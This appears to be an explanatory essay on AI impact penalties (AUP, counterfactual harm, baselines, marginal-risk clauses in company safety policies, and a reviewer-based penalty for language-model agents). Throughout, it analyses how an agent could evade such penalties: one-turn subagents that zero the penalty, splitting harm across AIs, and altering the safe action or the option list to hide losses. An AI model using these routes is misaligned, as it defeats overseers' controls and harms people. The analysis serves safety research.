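He described a loophole of his own in a version of AUP whose only auxiliary goal is staying switched on. An agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and restrains the agent whenever it tries to maximise its survival. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same while it gained any amount of power for its task.

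His first change is to use the agent's own task reward R as the auxiliary reward:

penalty = λ · |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

Turner reasoned that an agent seeks power in order to get more of R, so the designer should measure its ability to get R. The AUP reward is R minus a penalty, so the agent can never earn more AUP reward than the most R it could earn. A subagent that permanently kept the agent's ability to earn R low would therefore also limit how much AUP reward it could earn, leaving the agent no obvious reason to build the subagent.

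The Q-values include the reward for the current step, so this version penalises the agent for doing its task as well as for becoming more powerful. The second change removes the immediate reward from the comparison:

penalty = λ · |E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)]| / Q_R(s, ∅)

Here s′ is the state after action a, and s″ is the state after a no-op. The agent can now collect any amount of immediate reward, provided its future prospects stay the same. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if collecting the largest immediate reward is safe.

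The third change concerns the scale. Turner thought that an agent could raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power from people. The old denominator grows with the agent's power and shrinks the penalty just when it matters most. He replaced it with the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step:

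penalty = λ · |E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)]| / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

If doing nothing is already optimal, the denominator is zero, and the agent does nothing. The new scale also helps with the off switch, where the one-step comparison divided a tiny difference by a large number and the new formula divides it by another tiny difference.

Finally, Turner stopped penalising decreases:

penalty = λ · max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

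A cautious agent often passes up chances to earn R, and he didn't want to penalise it for that.

An invented example shows how much each change matters. An agent walks towards a goal with γ at 0.9. The last step earns a reward of 1, and there is nothing more to earn afterwards. The penalties, as multiples of λ, are:

| Version of the penalty | Each step towards the goal | The last step |
|---|---|---|
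| Own reward as auxiliary reward | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| New scale | 1.11 | 10 |
| Only gains penalised | 1.11 | 0 |

Without the final change, the agent would incur an enormous penalty for finishing, because finishing uses up its future reward. With the change, finishing carries no penalty, but each step on the best route carries a penalty of λ/γ, or about λ if γ is close to 1, so the total penalty grows with the length of the route.

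### The off-switch check

Turner tested the final equation in Correction, the gridworld where the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off switch. The earlier agent with a one-step comparison disabled the switch at any λ up to 1. The new agent did so only at a λ of 0.125 or less, so a much smaller λ is enough to protect the switch.

The two thresholds are hard to compare because the formulas use different scales. In the walking example, the penalty for the same step is ten times as large under the final equation as under the first of the revised ones. According to Turner, the penalty in Correction came from following the best route before reaching the goal. At a λ of 0.125, the penalties for about eight such steps cancel a reward of 1. The agent may therefore have left the switch alone because the penalty for the whole trip was too large, and a trip of the same length with no switch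 in the way might have deterred it just as much. Testing the agent in the same world with and without the switch would separate the two explanations.

Turner regarded the no-op as the only arbitrary choice left in the formula. He thought even a random action would work in its place, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent earn more R.

### A subagent that waits one turn

Armstrong answered with a new construction, based on a problem that a forum member called Ofer had found first. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a subagent, and that building one is close to the best way to earn R. The subagent's program depends on when the agent finishes it:

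- If the agent finishes on turn N, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn and then maximises R.
- If the agent finishes on turn N + 1, the subagent starts maximising R at once.

The subagent starts its real work at the same time whether the agent continues building or pauses, so at every turn of the construction the agent expects the same future reward either way. The difference E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)] is zero, and so is the penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent takes no-ops forever and incurs no penalty, while the subagent pursues R without limits.

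Turner asked why an agent would build a subagent that held back its own ability to earn R. Here the restraint lasts only one turn, because afterwards the agent's no-ops keep the penalty at zero. Turner's rule for a zero denominator might still block an exact version of the plan. If building is optimal and pausing loses nothing, then pausing is also optimal and the agent does nothing. However, Armstrong assumes only that building is close to optimal.

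Armstrong later added that the fundamental problem was the agent's power to restrict its own future actions, which lets it redefine its attainable utility. Turner mostly agreed and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do this. He still expected a solution because, he wrote, problems that critics said doomed AUP had repeatedly turned out to be design choices he could fix.

He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after k successes in n attempts as (k + 1)/(n + 2). A hypothetical eight fixes in eight attempts would give 90%. But the rule treats all attempts alike, and four changes to the formula had just failed to fix the subagent problem. Turner acknowledged that this was evidence of a harder problem, but he didn't consider it strong.

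### Is the agent's own reward the right thing to measure?

Krakovna rejected the revised penalty for reasons unrelated to subagents. Random auxiliary rewards cover many outcomes that people might care about, but the agent's own reward usually leaves most of them out, which is why an impact measure is needed. She expected the revised penalty to do badly in SafeLife, where an agent could destroy every green pattern without getting better at its task.

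Turner agreed that the revised penalty would do badly there, but he still gave priority to preventing power-seeking, because an agent that people can control has a reason not to break their vases. Krakovna answered with the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If one of them escaped and caused a pandemic that killed most of the life on Earth, the AI might be no better at designing viruses than before, so the revised penalty would not apply, though it would apply if the AI read a biology textbook.

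She also suspected that setting the task reward against a penalty on the same reward would produce an agent that either did nothing or pursued its task without restraint, depending on λ. To test this, she suggested an environment with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. The designer would need to find a λ at which the agent chooses the first.

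Rohin Shah questioned the idea behind the equations because he didn't see how an agent could pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants plenty of paperclips this month but will fire him if he expands production. Shah thought this worked only because the employer had said what counts as expansion. He wasn't sure whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to better steel. He was even less sure what the rule would mean for an agent trying to cure cancer.

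Turner thought these were good questions and still believed the idea had some merit, but he conceded that his preliminary equations didn't work as well as he would have liked. He wasn't confident about going back to random rewards either, because a machine that holds the agent's auxiliary attainable utilities constant would defeat those too.

### Making subagents inherit the rules

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents a later design that deals with subagents directly. The agent has an explicit "spawn" action that starts a new process with a given program, and every process it spawns inherits its values. In order of priority, these are deference to people, a working off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task. Because a subagent is penalized for its own impact, the agent can't use it to hold power without a penalty.

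The paper proves a limit on how likely the agent is to act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step within a fixed number of rounds, if the errors in its values and planning are small enough. The result covers subagents because the description of the world lists every running subagent.

Armstrong's robot never uses a spawn action, though. It moves three parts together, writes a program and attaches some legs. To apply the inheritance rule, the designer would have to recognise these steps as the creation of a subagent, which is the difficulty the boulder was meant to illustrate. The new design gives people a chance to notice, because deference makes the agent wait for approval before it acts. The protection then depends much more on the person who approves each step than on the impact penalty.

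Inspecting the finished subagent would not settle whether it will ever violate the rules. The paper proves that no general procedure can decide this for an arbitrary agent, such as one whose values an attacker has overwritten. It offers a feasible check for a limited number of steps, but a subagent with a program like the one Armstrong describes could pass by waiting until the check is over.

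## When other actors set the baseline

Even without a subagent, an agent can get a low impact score for serious damage if someone else was going to do the damage anyway. Suppose an agent laying a cable fells all ten trees in an orchard, and each lost tree counts as one unit of harm. Compared with an untouched orchard, the agent's impact is 10. But suppose a contractor with the wrong address was going to fell nine of the trees that afternoon. Compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, its impact is 1, because only one tree would have survived. If the contractor was going to fell all ten, the agent's impact is 0, even though it felled every tree.

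The inaction baseline gives these scores, as does the stepwise inaction baseline if its rollouts run until the afternoon. The contractor also turns up in Armstrong and Levinstein's world where nobody managed to switch the AI on. The starting-state baseline gives the full 10, but it also leads agents to take sushi away from people.

The score is low because the agent's damage replaces the contractor's. If the orchard had nineteen trees and the contractor went on to fell nine others, the agent's ten would add to the contractor's nine, and the score would be 10.

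Philosophers call this pattern pre-emption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case where two causal routes could each have produced an outcome, but one operates and prevents the other from operating. There are two related problems. Several systems can do harm together while each adds little to what the others do, and someone can deliberately start a rival process so that the agent's harm scores as small.

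### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose an objective with the same form as an impact penalty:

total = U − λ · h

Here U is the utility of the person affected, and h is the harm the action does to that person. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken some default action:

h = E[max(U(default) − U(actual), 0)]

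The average E covers whatever remains uncertain once the actual outcome is known.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but half the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. Calculating this difference requires a causal model of what would have happened to the same patient, not just survival rates. Krakovna and colleagues wanted the same kind of comparison for the clumsy visitor and the vase.

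Suppose the owner's utility in the orchard example is the number of trees standing, and the default action is to leave the trees alone. The harm is then 1 if the contractor would have felled nine trees and 0 if he would have felled ten, the same values the inaction baseline gives.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption with a second version of the formula, which counts only some of the paths from an action to its outcome. Felling the trees affects the owner directly and also sends the contractor home. To ignore the second path, the modeller keeps the contractor's behaviour as it actually was. He felled nothing, so in the imagined world where the agent fells nothing either, all ten trees are standing, and the harm is 10. They apply the same method to the case of Alice, who steals a man's golf clubs moments before another thief would have.

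Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, d, in place of a default action. Their definition gives a yes or no. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's actual utility is below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one. In testing this, the modeller may hold any other variables at their actual values.

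The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse with nothing held fixed.

If d is 10, because the owner is entitled to all his trees, the agent's felling meets both conditions. Ten trees survive if the contractor's felling is held at zero and the agent's action is changed. The harm is also strict, since without the agent the owner would have kept one tree or none, which is no worse than what happened. Beckers and colleagues give a military example with the same structure, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and everyone would have died either way. Their definition counts the bombing as harm.

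They measure the amount of harm in a companion paper. As Richens and colleagues restate that formula, it is the gap between the person's actual utility and either d or the better outcome, whichever is lower. The two accounts then give these results for the orchard:

| Method | Contractor would have felled nine | Contractor would have felled ten |
|---|---|---|
| Default action, all paths | 1 | 0 |
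| Default action, contractor's behaviour held fixed | 10 | 10 |
| Default utility of ten trees | 10 | 10 |
| Default utility set to what the contractor would have left | 1 | 0 |

Each account can give either the intuitive answer of 10 or the inaction baseline's answer, depending on a choice the modeller makes before calculating.

### What the modeller has to decide

Ignoring the other actor is sometimes a mistake. Suppose a fire is about to destroy nine of an orchard's ten trees, and the agent fells six to stop it. If all paths count, the harm is zero, because the owner keeps four trees instead of one. If the modeller holds the fire's damage at its actual value, which is zero because the agent stopped it, the harm is six. A penalty of that size might lead the agent to let the orchard burn.

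Richens and colleagues discuss two cases that share a single causal model. In the first, a thief takes $1 from a man whom a better thief was about to rob of $2. In the second, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Many people would say that the thief did harm and the shooter didn't, although the variables and numbers are the same. To fit these intuitions, Richens and colleagues ignore the action's effect on the other actor in the robbery but include it in the shooting. This approach requires someone to have intuitions about each case first, but an impact penalty has to score actions that nobody has considered in advance.

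Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues answer that medical researchers make the same choices whenever they measure a treatment's effect. The researchers must choose what to compare the treatment with and which pathways count, because the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify either.

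The default utility also involves such choices. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The system allows a driver 10 seconds to respond to a warning, so it steers into the safety fence without warning the driver, Bob, who suffers a minor injury. They set his utility at 0 for the collision, 0.5 for the fence and 1 for no injury. If the car's only options are to hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob claims that he could have swerved round the vehicle if the car had warned him. If the modeller adds a warning to the list of options and believes Bob, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues see it as a strength that their definition shows exactly what the two sides disagree about, and they don't try to settle the dispute.

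Holding variables fixed can also make a decision count as harmful when it seems to have done no harm. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer must decide whether to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier only if the officer attempts a rescue, and another only if he doesn't. The officer doesn't, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the first sharpshooter's behaviour is held fixed at what he actually did, which was not to fire, then neither sharpshooter fires in the hypothetical rescue and the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore counts as harmful, although nothing he could have done would have saved the soldier.

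A fixed default utility can also miss harm. If Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague gives him the same amount, Bob is back at his default and the theft no longer counts as harm. The same happens in the orchard if the agent fells the trees and a charity replants them.

Beckers and colleagues similarly object that when harm is measured against a default action, an agent that takes the default never counts as doing harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines would score zero even if the prescription caused a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the zero means only that the action is harmless compared with itself, and that the modeller can compare the prescription with no treatment instead.

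Later work still needs a comparison. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes looking for causes in an appropriately simplified model that leaves out the backup process, which is the contractor in the orchard example. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a causal measure of harm for an AI's decisions, and this measure also needs a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome.

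The evidence for these definitions is mostly worked examples. Richens and colleagues also applied their penalty to a model of drug doses, where it led to considerably less harmful doses without losing effectiveness, but their set-up has one agent taking one action. Checking for harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition is computationally intractable in general. They expect real models to have few variables, which seems optimistic for an agent that has to score every action it takes.

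### Harm that several systems do together

When two actors cause harm together, a score that compares each one's action with a baseline can assign responsibility to neither. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) presents a score for how much one road user's move restricts another's safe moves, compared with a reference move. In one test, two vehicles accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary vehicle between them. The stationary vehicle has no safe move left, yet the other two both score zero, because if either had made its reference move, the other would still have caused a collision. The paper describes this as a limitation of scoring individuals and points to work on group responsibility.

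Armstrong and Levinstein listed a similar problem among the known issues with low-impact AI. A series of systems could have a large impact through their separate decisions even though no single system does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence or outputs. They describe this as a patch for one problem, which doesn't rule out others.

A small calculation shows what the patch does. Suppose two systems both act and do 10 units of damage between them. One system's measured impact depends on what the designer assumes about the other:

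| How the damage arises | Other system's action taken as given | Other system treated as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Either system is enough | 0 | 10 |
| Each system adds 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only both together are enough | 10 | 0 |

Treating the other system as absent fixes the case where either is enough and breaks the case where both are needed.

Armstrong and Levinstein use that second effect deliberately in another part of their paper. They imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that can deflect it. A low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the planet is a large impact. So they use two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate and cares only about worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying the coordinate has little impact. But both AIs are running, so the laser deflects the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the AIs can move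 around and notice each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it knows to be false.

Armstrong and Levinstein expect this design to still prevent dangerous extra actions, such as one AI escaping and taking over. That seems right for damage that one AI could do alone, but a harmful plan that divides into two parts, each harmless on its own, would pass just as the coordinates do.

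With two systems, a designer could compute both columns and use the larger number, but this doesn't work for bigger groups. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Any one mine made no difference, whether the other four are taken as given or treated as absent. Its contribution appears only if the comparison includes exactly one other mine.

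Under the causal definition of Beckers and colleagues, no single exposure caused the disease, but any four together did, because removing four leaves only one, which is too few to cause it. Each exposure is therefore part of a cause. The definition attributes the harm to the group without dividing it among the members, but an impact penalty for a single system would require that division.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes another approach, based on the order of events, in which an agent is responsible if its action removed the last possibility of a harmless outcome. Here the second mine is responsible and the other four are not. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five companies liable, although precautions by any one of them alone would have changed nothing.

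### Moving the baseline on purpose

Someone who wants an agent to do damage can exploit pre-emption by arranging for the damage to happen if the agent doesn't do it. Suppose a developer wants an orchard gone. The direct cable route through it is worth 4 units of reward to the agent, λ is 1, and felling the trees scores 10, so the agent goes around the orchard. The developer then books a contractor to fell all ten trees next week unless they are already down.

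If the contractor will come with probability p and the measure uses expected damage, the impact of felling the trees falls to 10(1 − p). The agent fells them once this is below 4, which happens when p is above 0.6, even if the contractor never starts work. If the contractor is certain to come, the impact is zero and no value of λ protects the orchard.

The developer hasn't changed the agent, its reward or its model of the world, and the agent's forecast is accurate. The inaction baseline includes the developer's booking of the contractor because that booking would exist even if the agent had never acted. If the agent had booked the contractor itself, the baseline would help it less, since it would not include the booking.

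Holding the contractor's behaviour fixed would restore the score of 10, but the same rule makes the agent let the fire burn. To exclude the booking from the baseline but keep the fire in it, a designer needs to know why each process started. The agent may not be able to distinguish the developer's booking, which is there only to change the score, from the owner's own plan to replace old trees, which is a legitimate part of the baseline.

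This example is hypothetical, but under AI companies' actual safety policies, one organisation's conduct can lower the standard for another. These policies are not evidence that anyone has done so to move the baseline.

### Marginal risk

Developers of large AI models often assess "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. The paper reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

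Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than earlier models did, and that companies consider a 10% increase acceptable.

| Release | Increase over a post-AI baseline | Increase over a pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 10% | 159% |

Every release passes the post-AI test. The stepwise inaction baseline has a similar weakness because it also treats the results of earlier actions as the default. Here, other companies may have taken those earlier actions, so no company has to take more than one small step.

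There is still a good case for assessing marginal risk. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors in their policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but they call the general approach sensible. Absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, while a comparison can be informative even when the total risk is unknown. If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, strict safeguards on another may protect very few people. Safeguards also take time and money, and a careful company may fall behind a careless one.

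Other industries use relative standards too. Biosecurity researchers sometimes reason that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already do, but they work under much stricter regulation than AI developers. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule compares the new system with good current practice, whereas a comparison with a competitor's weakly protected model can lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival has had more deaths.

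### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to other developers' models. The texts below were the latest versions in October 2025:

| Company and date of text | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures |
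| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Counts a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
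| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Companies revise these documents often, so the table isn't a guide to what they permit in late 2026. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. The company broadened the clause a year later. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a sentence that made its adoption of safety protocols depend partly on other organisations, then removed the sentence in September.

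The clauses also differ in how much they allow. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. OpenAI set more conditions, requiring itself to confirm the other developer's conduct rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than that developer. Microsoft's and Amazon's texts describe how the companies assess a model and don't mention lowering safeguards in response to a competitor.

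Meta's threshold is the same kind of counterfactual test that fails for the two vehicles. If either of two models would be enough for an attack, the attack doesn't depend on either one, so neither is critical if the threshold is read literally. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

### Does the total stay the same?

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that lowering safeguards in these circumstances would add little to total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's weaker model, can easily switch to it, and can't do anything with a second weak model that they couldn't do with the first. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold, citing Jones and colleagues (2024) on combining models that are individually safe.

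For accidents, the argument is even weaker. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault reaches more people. The risk of losing control may also add up. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. The first model doesn't make the second any safer, so this harm resembles the nineteen-tree orchard, where the agent's damage added to the contractor's.

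A company also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when evaluating even its own model is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and a company has an interest in believing that its own are better.

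Errors of this kind can turn a limited concession into a continuing decline in safeguards. Suppose two companies both have safeguards at level 10, and each underestimates the other's by 10%. One company lowers its safeguards to just above 9, believing it is still ahead. The other then estimates its rival's level at about 8.1 and lowers its own to just above that. After ten such reductions, the level is about 3.5. With accurate estimates, neither company would have had a reason to lower its safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective doesn't prevent this decline by itself, because both companies believe they are meeting it. Its requirements for rigorous confirmation and shared information do more to prevent it.

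Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could erode. One developer could abandon its safeguards and set off a rapid race to the bottom, or many small, separately reasonable increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. They consider both plausible but report no case in which a company lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. The existence of such clauses is well documented, but the erosion is a prediction based on incentives. The opposite claim, that total risk would hardly change, is also an argument unsupported by data.

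*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company can report risk against both baselines with little extra work. In the invented series of releases, the tenth model's report would then show a 159% increase over the pre-AI baseline beside the 10% increase over the post-AI baseline. Reducing total risk is harder for any one company, since most of the increase came from models it may not control.

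## Impact penalties for language-model agents

An agent that answers email or edits code acts in an environment with too many states to list. The state includes mailboxes, files and websites, most of which the agent has not read. Its actions can be any text it can produce. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also requires learning how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary reward. In SafeLife, this took a million steps for a single reward, and an agent can't take a million trial steps in a real office.

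AUP also compares each action with a no-op, but a language-model agent has no obvious no-op. It could stop, send an empty reply or ask the user a question, and these have different consequences. For example, a customer who never hears back may cancel an order. In a text adventure, the player has to pick one of the listed options, so doing nothing is impossible.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a May 2026 paper by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the parts that a language-model agent lacks. It also addresses their more general complaint that AUP gives designers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety.

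### Reviewers' scores in place of Q-values

At each step, the agent has a short list of possible actions and rates how useful each would be, U(s, a). One action on the list, a₀, is the designated safe action. Several reviewers then score every action. A reviewer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that produces a number. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

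where qᵢ is the score from reviewer i. The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a), and chooses the safe action if there is a tie.

Here is an invented example with three reviewers, in which a user wants to answer a customer's email:

| Action | Usefulness | Reviewers' scores | Penalty Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user first (the safe action) | 4 | 9, 9, 8 | 0 |
| Send the reply | 8 | 8, 9, 8 | 1 |
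| Send the reply and rewrite an internal ticket | 9 | 4, 6, 7 | 9 |

With λ at 0, the agent rewrites the ticket. Once λ is above 0.125, it only sends the reply, and from λ = 4 it always asks first.

A Q-value estimates how well the agent could pursue a goal after taking an action, while a reviewer's score rates the action itself. Reviewers can therefore object to distant damage, which AUP misses. But they can object to a gain in power only if they recognise it as one.

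The comparison starts afresh at every step, as with the stepwise inaction baseline, but the designer can designate braking as the safe action for a car at a red light. Lindner and colleagues wanted this kind of safe baseline.

### Letting losses set λ

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty strength:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept and η is the step size for updating λ. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one full loss.

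Adding up all the updates gives the average loss so far:

average loss = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η(t + 1))

The average can stay above the target only if λ keeps growing. But there is a level, λ̄, at which the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the safe action. That action causes no loss, so λ falls again and never exceeds λ̄ + η. Overman and Bayati therefore obtain the bound

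average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

If the agent only ever faced the email example, λ̄ would be 4. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1, the extra term would be 41 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.4 percentage points after 10,000, so the bound is loose for short runs.

It holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses. However, it assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that at least one reviewer distinguishes every other action from the safe one, and that the system observes each loss exactly and immediately. Limited delays and random errors that average out only add terms that shrink over time. But systematic errors don't shrink, so if a judge can be wrong by up to 0.03 in the same direction every time, the true average loss can stay 0.03 above the target.

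If reviewers score less accurately, the designer needs a higher λ. Suppose only the ticket rewrite is harmful. Its penalty is 9, and no action is more than 5 points more useful than the safe one, so any λ of at least 5/9, or about 0.56, prevents harm. If each reviewer can be off by 1 point on every score, that penalty could fall to 3, and the designer would need a λ of at least 5/3, or about 1.67, to be sure of preventing harm.

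Turner's theorem about a safe range of λ assumes that the designer starts with a strict penalty and relaxes it before anything goes wrong. Overman and Bayati's method learns the right λ from losses, so some losses must occur first. They acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

The update rule also allows λ to fall below zero after a period without harm, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for departing from the safe action. The designer can prevent this by stopping λ at zero, as Overman and Bayati did in one of their experiments.

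### Results in text adventures

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text-based adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing, deception and physical harm. Overman and Bayati used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as reviewers. The reviewers looked at harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. For the safe action, the researchers took whichever option had the fewest violations. They started λ at 0 and ran each setting 10 times for 100 steps, in two games:

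| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5% target to the short runs. In the first game, the 15% target reduced violations by 41% without reducing reward, while the 5% target reduced reward by about a quarter. In the second game, even the loosest target reduced reward by 21%. In a separate coding test, each rate of bad outcomes was within four percentage points of its target.

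The violation figures are based on a loss, which at each step is the number of violations in the chosen option minus the number in the least bad option available. An agent that always takes the least bad option therefore scores 0%, even when every option includes a violation. The loss can also exceed 1, whereas the theorem assumes it is at most 1, and Overman and Bayati don't mention rescaling it. They used separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count the violations, so the results depend on how well that model recognises them.

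Another experiment compared the method, which uses an adjustable λ, with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where the agent should avoid animals whose numbers rise and fall with the seasons. With λ at 0.2, the AUP agent did harm on 22.5% of its steps and earned a reward of 62. The agent with the adjustable λ did harm on 22.9% of its steps and earned 70, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

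### If the safe action is harmful

The bound relies on losses stopping once the agent takes only the safe action. The same proof works even if losses continue, as long as they never average more than α over any stretch of some fixed length.

If the supposedly safe action's losses average more than α, the update rule makes matters worse. Suppose the target is 5% and this action causes a full loss 30% of the time. Once λ passes λ̄, the agent takes the action at every step, and the resulting losses raise λ further, which strengthens the agent's preference for the same action. The average loss approaches 30%, even if another option on the list would have caused none. The equation for the average loss still holds, but it no longer bounds the loss because λ can grow without limit.

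Altering the safe action also changes the penalty for every other action. In the email example, suppose someone replaces "ask the user first" with "rewrite the ticket and wait", which the reviewers score 4, 6 and 7. The penalties become:

| Action | Original safe action | Altered safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Send the reply | 1 | 8 |
| Send the reply and rewrite the ticket | 9 | 0 |

The agent now rewrites the ticket at every λ ≥ 0, because rewriting is the most useful action and has no penalty. Each loss raises λ, which only makes the harmless reply less attractive. The penalty is larger for the harmless action than for the harmful one, as it was for the car whose baseline was a crash.

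Here the system at least records the losses, but when loss is measured relative to the available options, as in the MACHIAVELLI experiment, someone can hide it by changing those options. If three options contain 0, 2 and 3 violations, choosing the second counts as a loss of 2, but if someone removes the first option, the same choice counts as a loss of 0. The recorded average then meets the target and stays within the bound, even though the agent commits two violations at every step.

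The seasonal gridworld may break the assumption. Its safe action is to stay put, and harm is measured as the number of animals in the square where the agent ends up. Animals can appear in the agent's own square, so waiting can cause harm. In a summer comparison, the AUP agent waited longer than the other agent and did more harm, 88 against 61. Overman and Bayati attribute this to the fixed λ, but harm done while waiting could be part of the explanation.

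They did test whether the choice of safe action matters. In the coding test with a target of 10%, they tried four ways of selecting it:

| How the safe action was selected | Rate of bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| A fixed fallback | 10.4% |
| The lowest penalty | 11.1% |
| The best worst score from any reviewer | 9.8% |
| The highest average score | 10.7% |

The second rule is circular as written, since the penalty is itself measured from the safe action. All four rules are meant to select a harmless action. The test suggests that the choice among sensible fallbacks has little effect on the result, but it doesn't cover fallbacks that are harmful by design or altered during the run.

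### AUP as one rule among five

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of AUP that has no λ to tune. The proposal is meant to make an agent corrigible, so that it accepts shutdown and correction. Low impact ranks fourth among the agent's five values, above only the task. Nayebi includes it because the higher-ranked values of deference and truthfulness don't rule out irreversible actions that nobody knowingly approved, since an honest message can still omit something the person needed to know.

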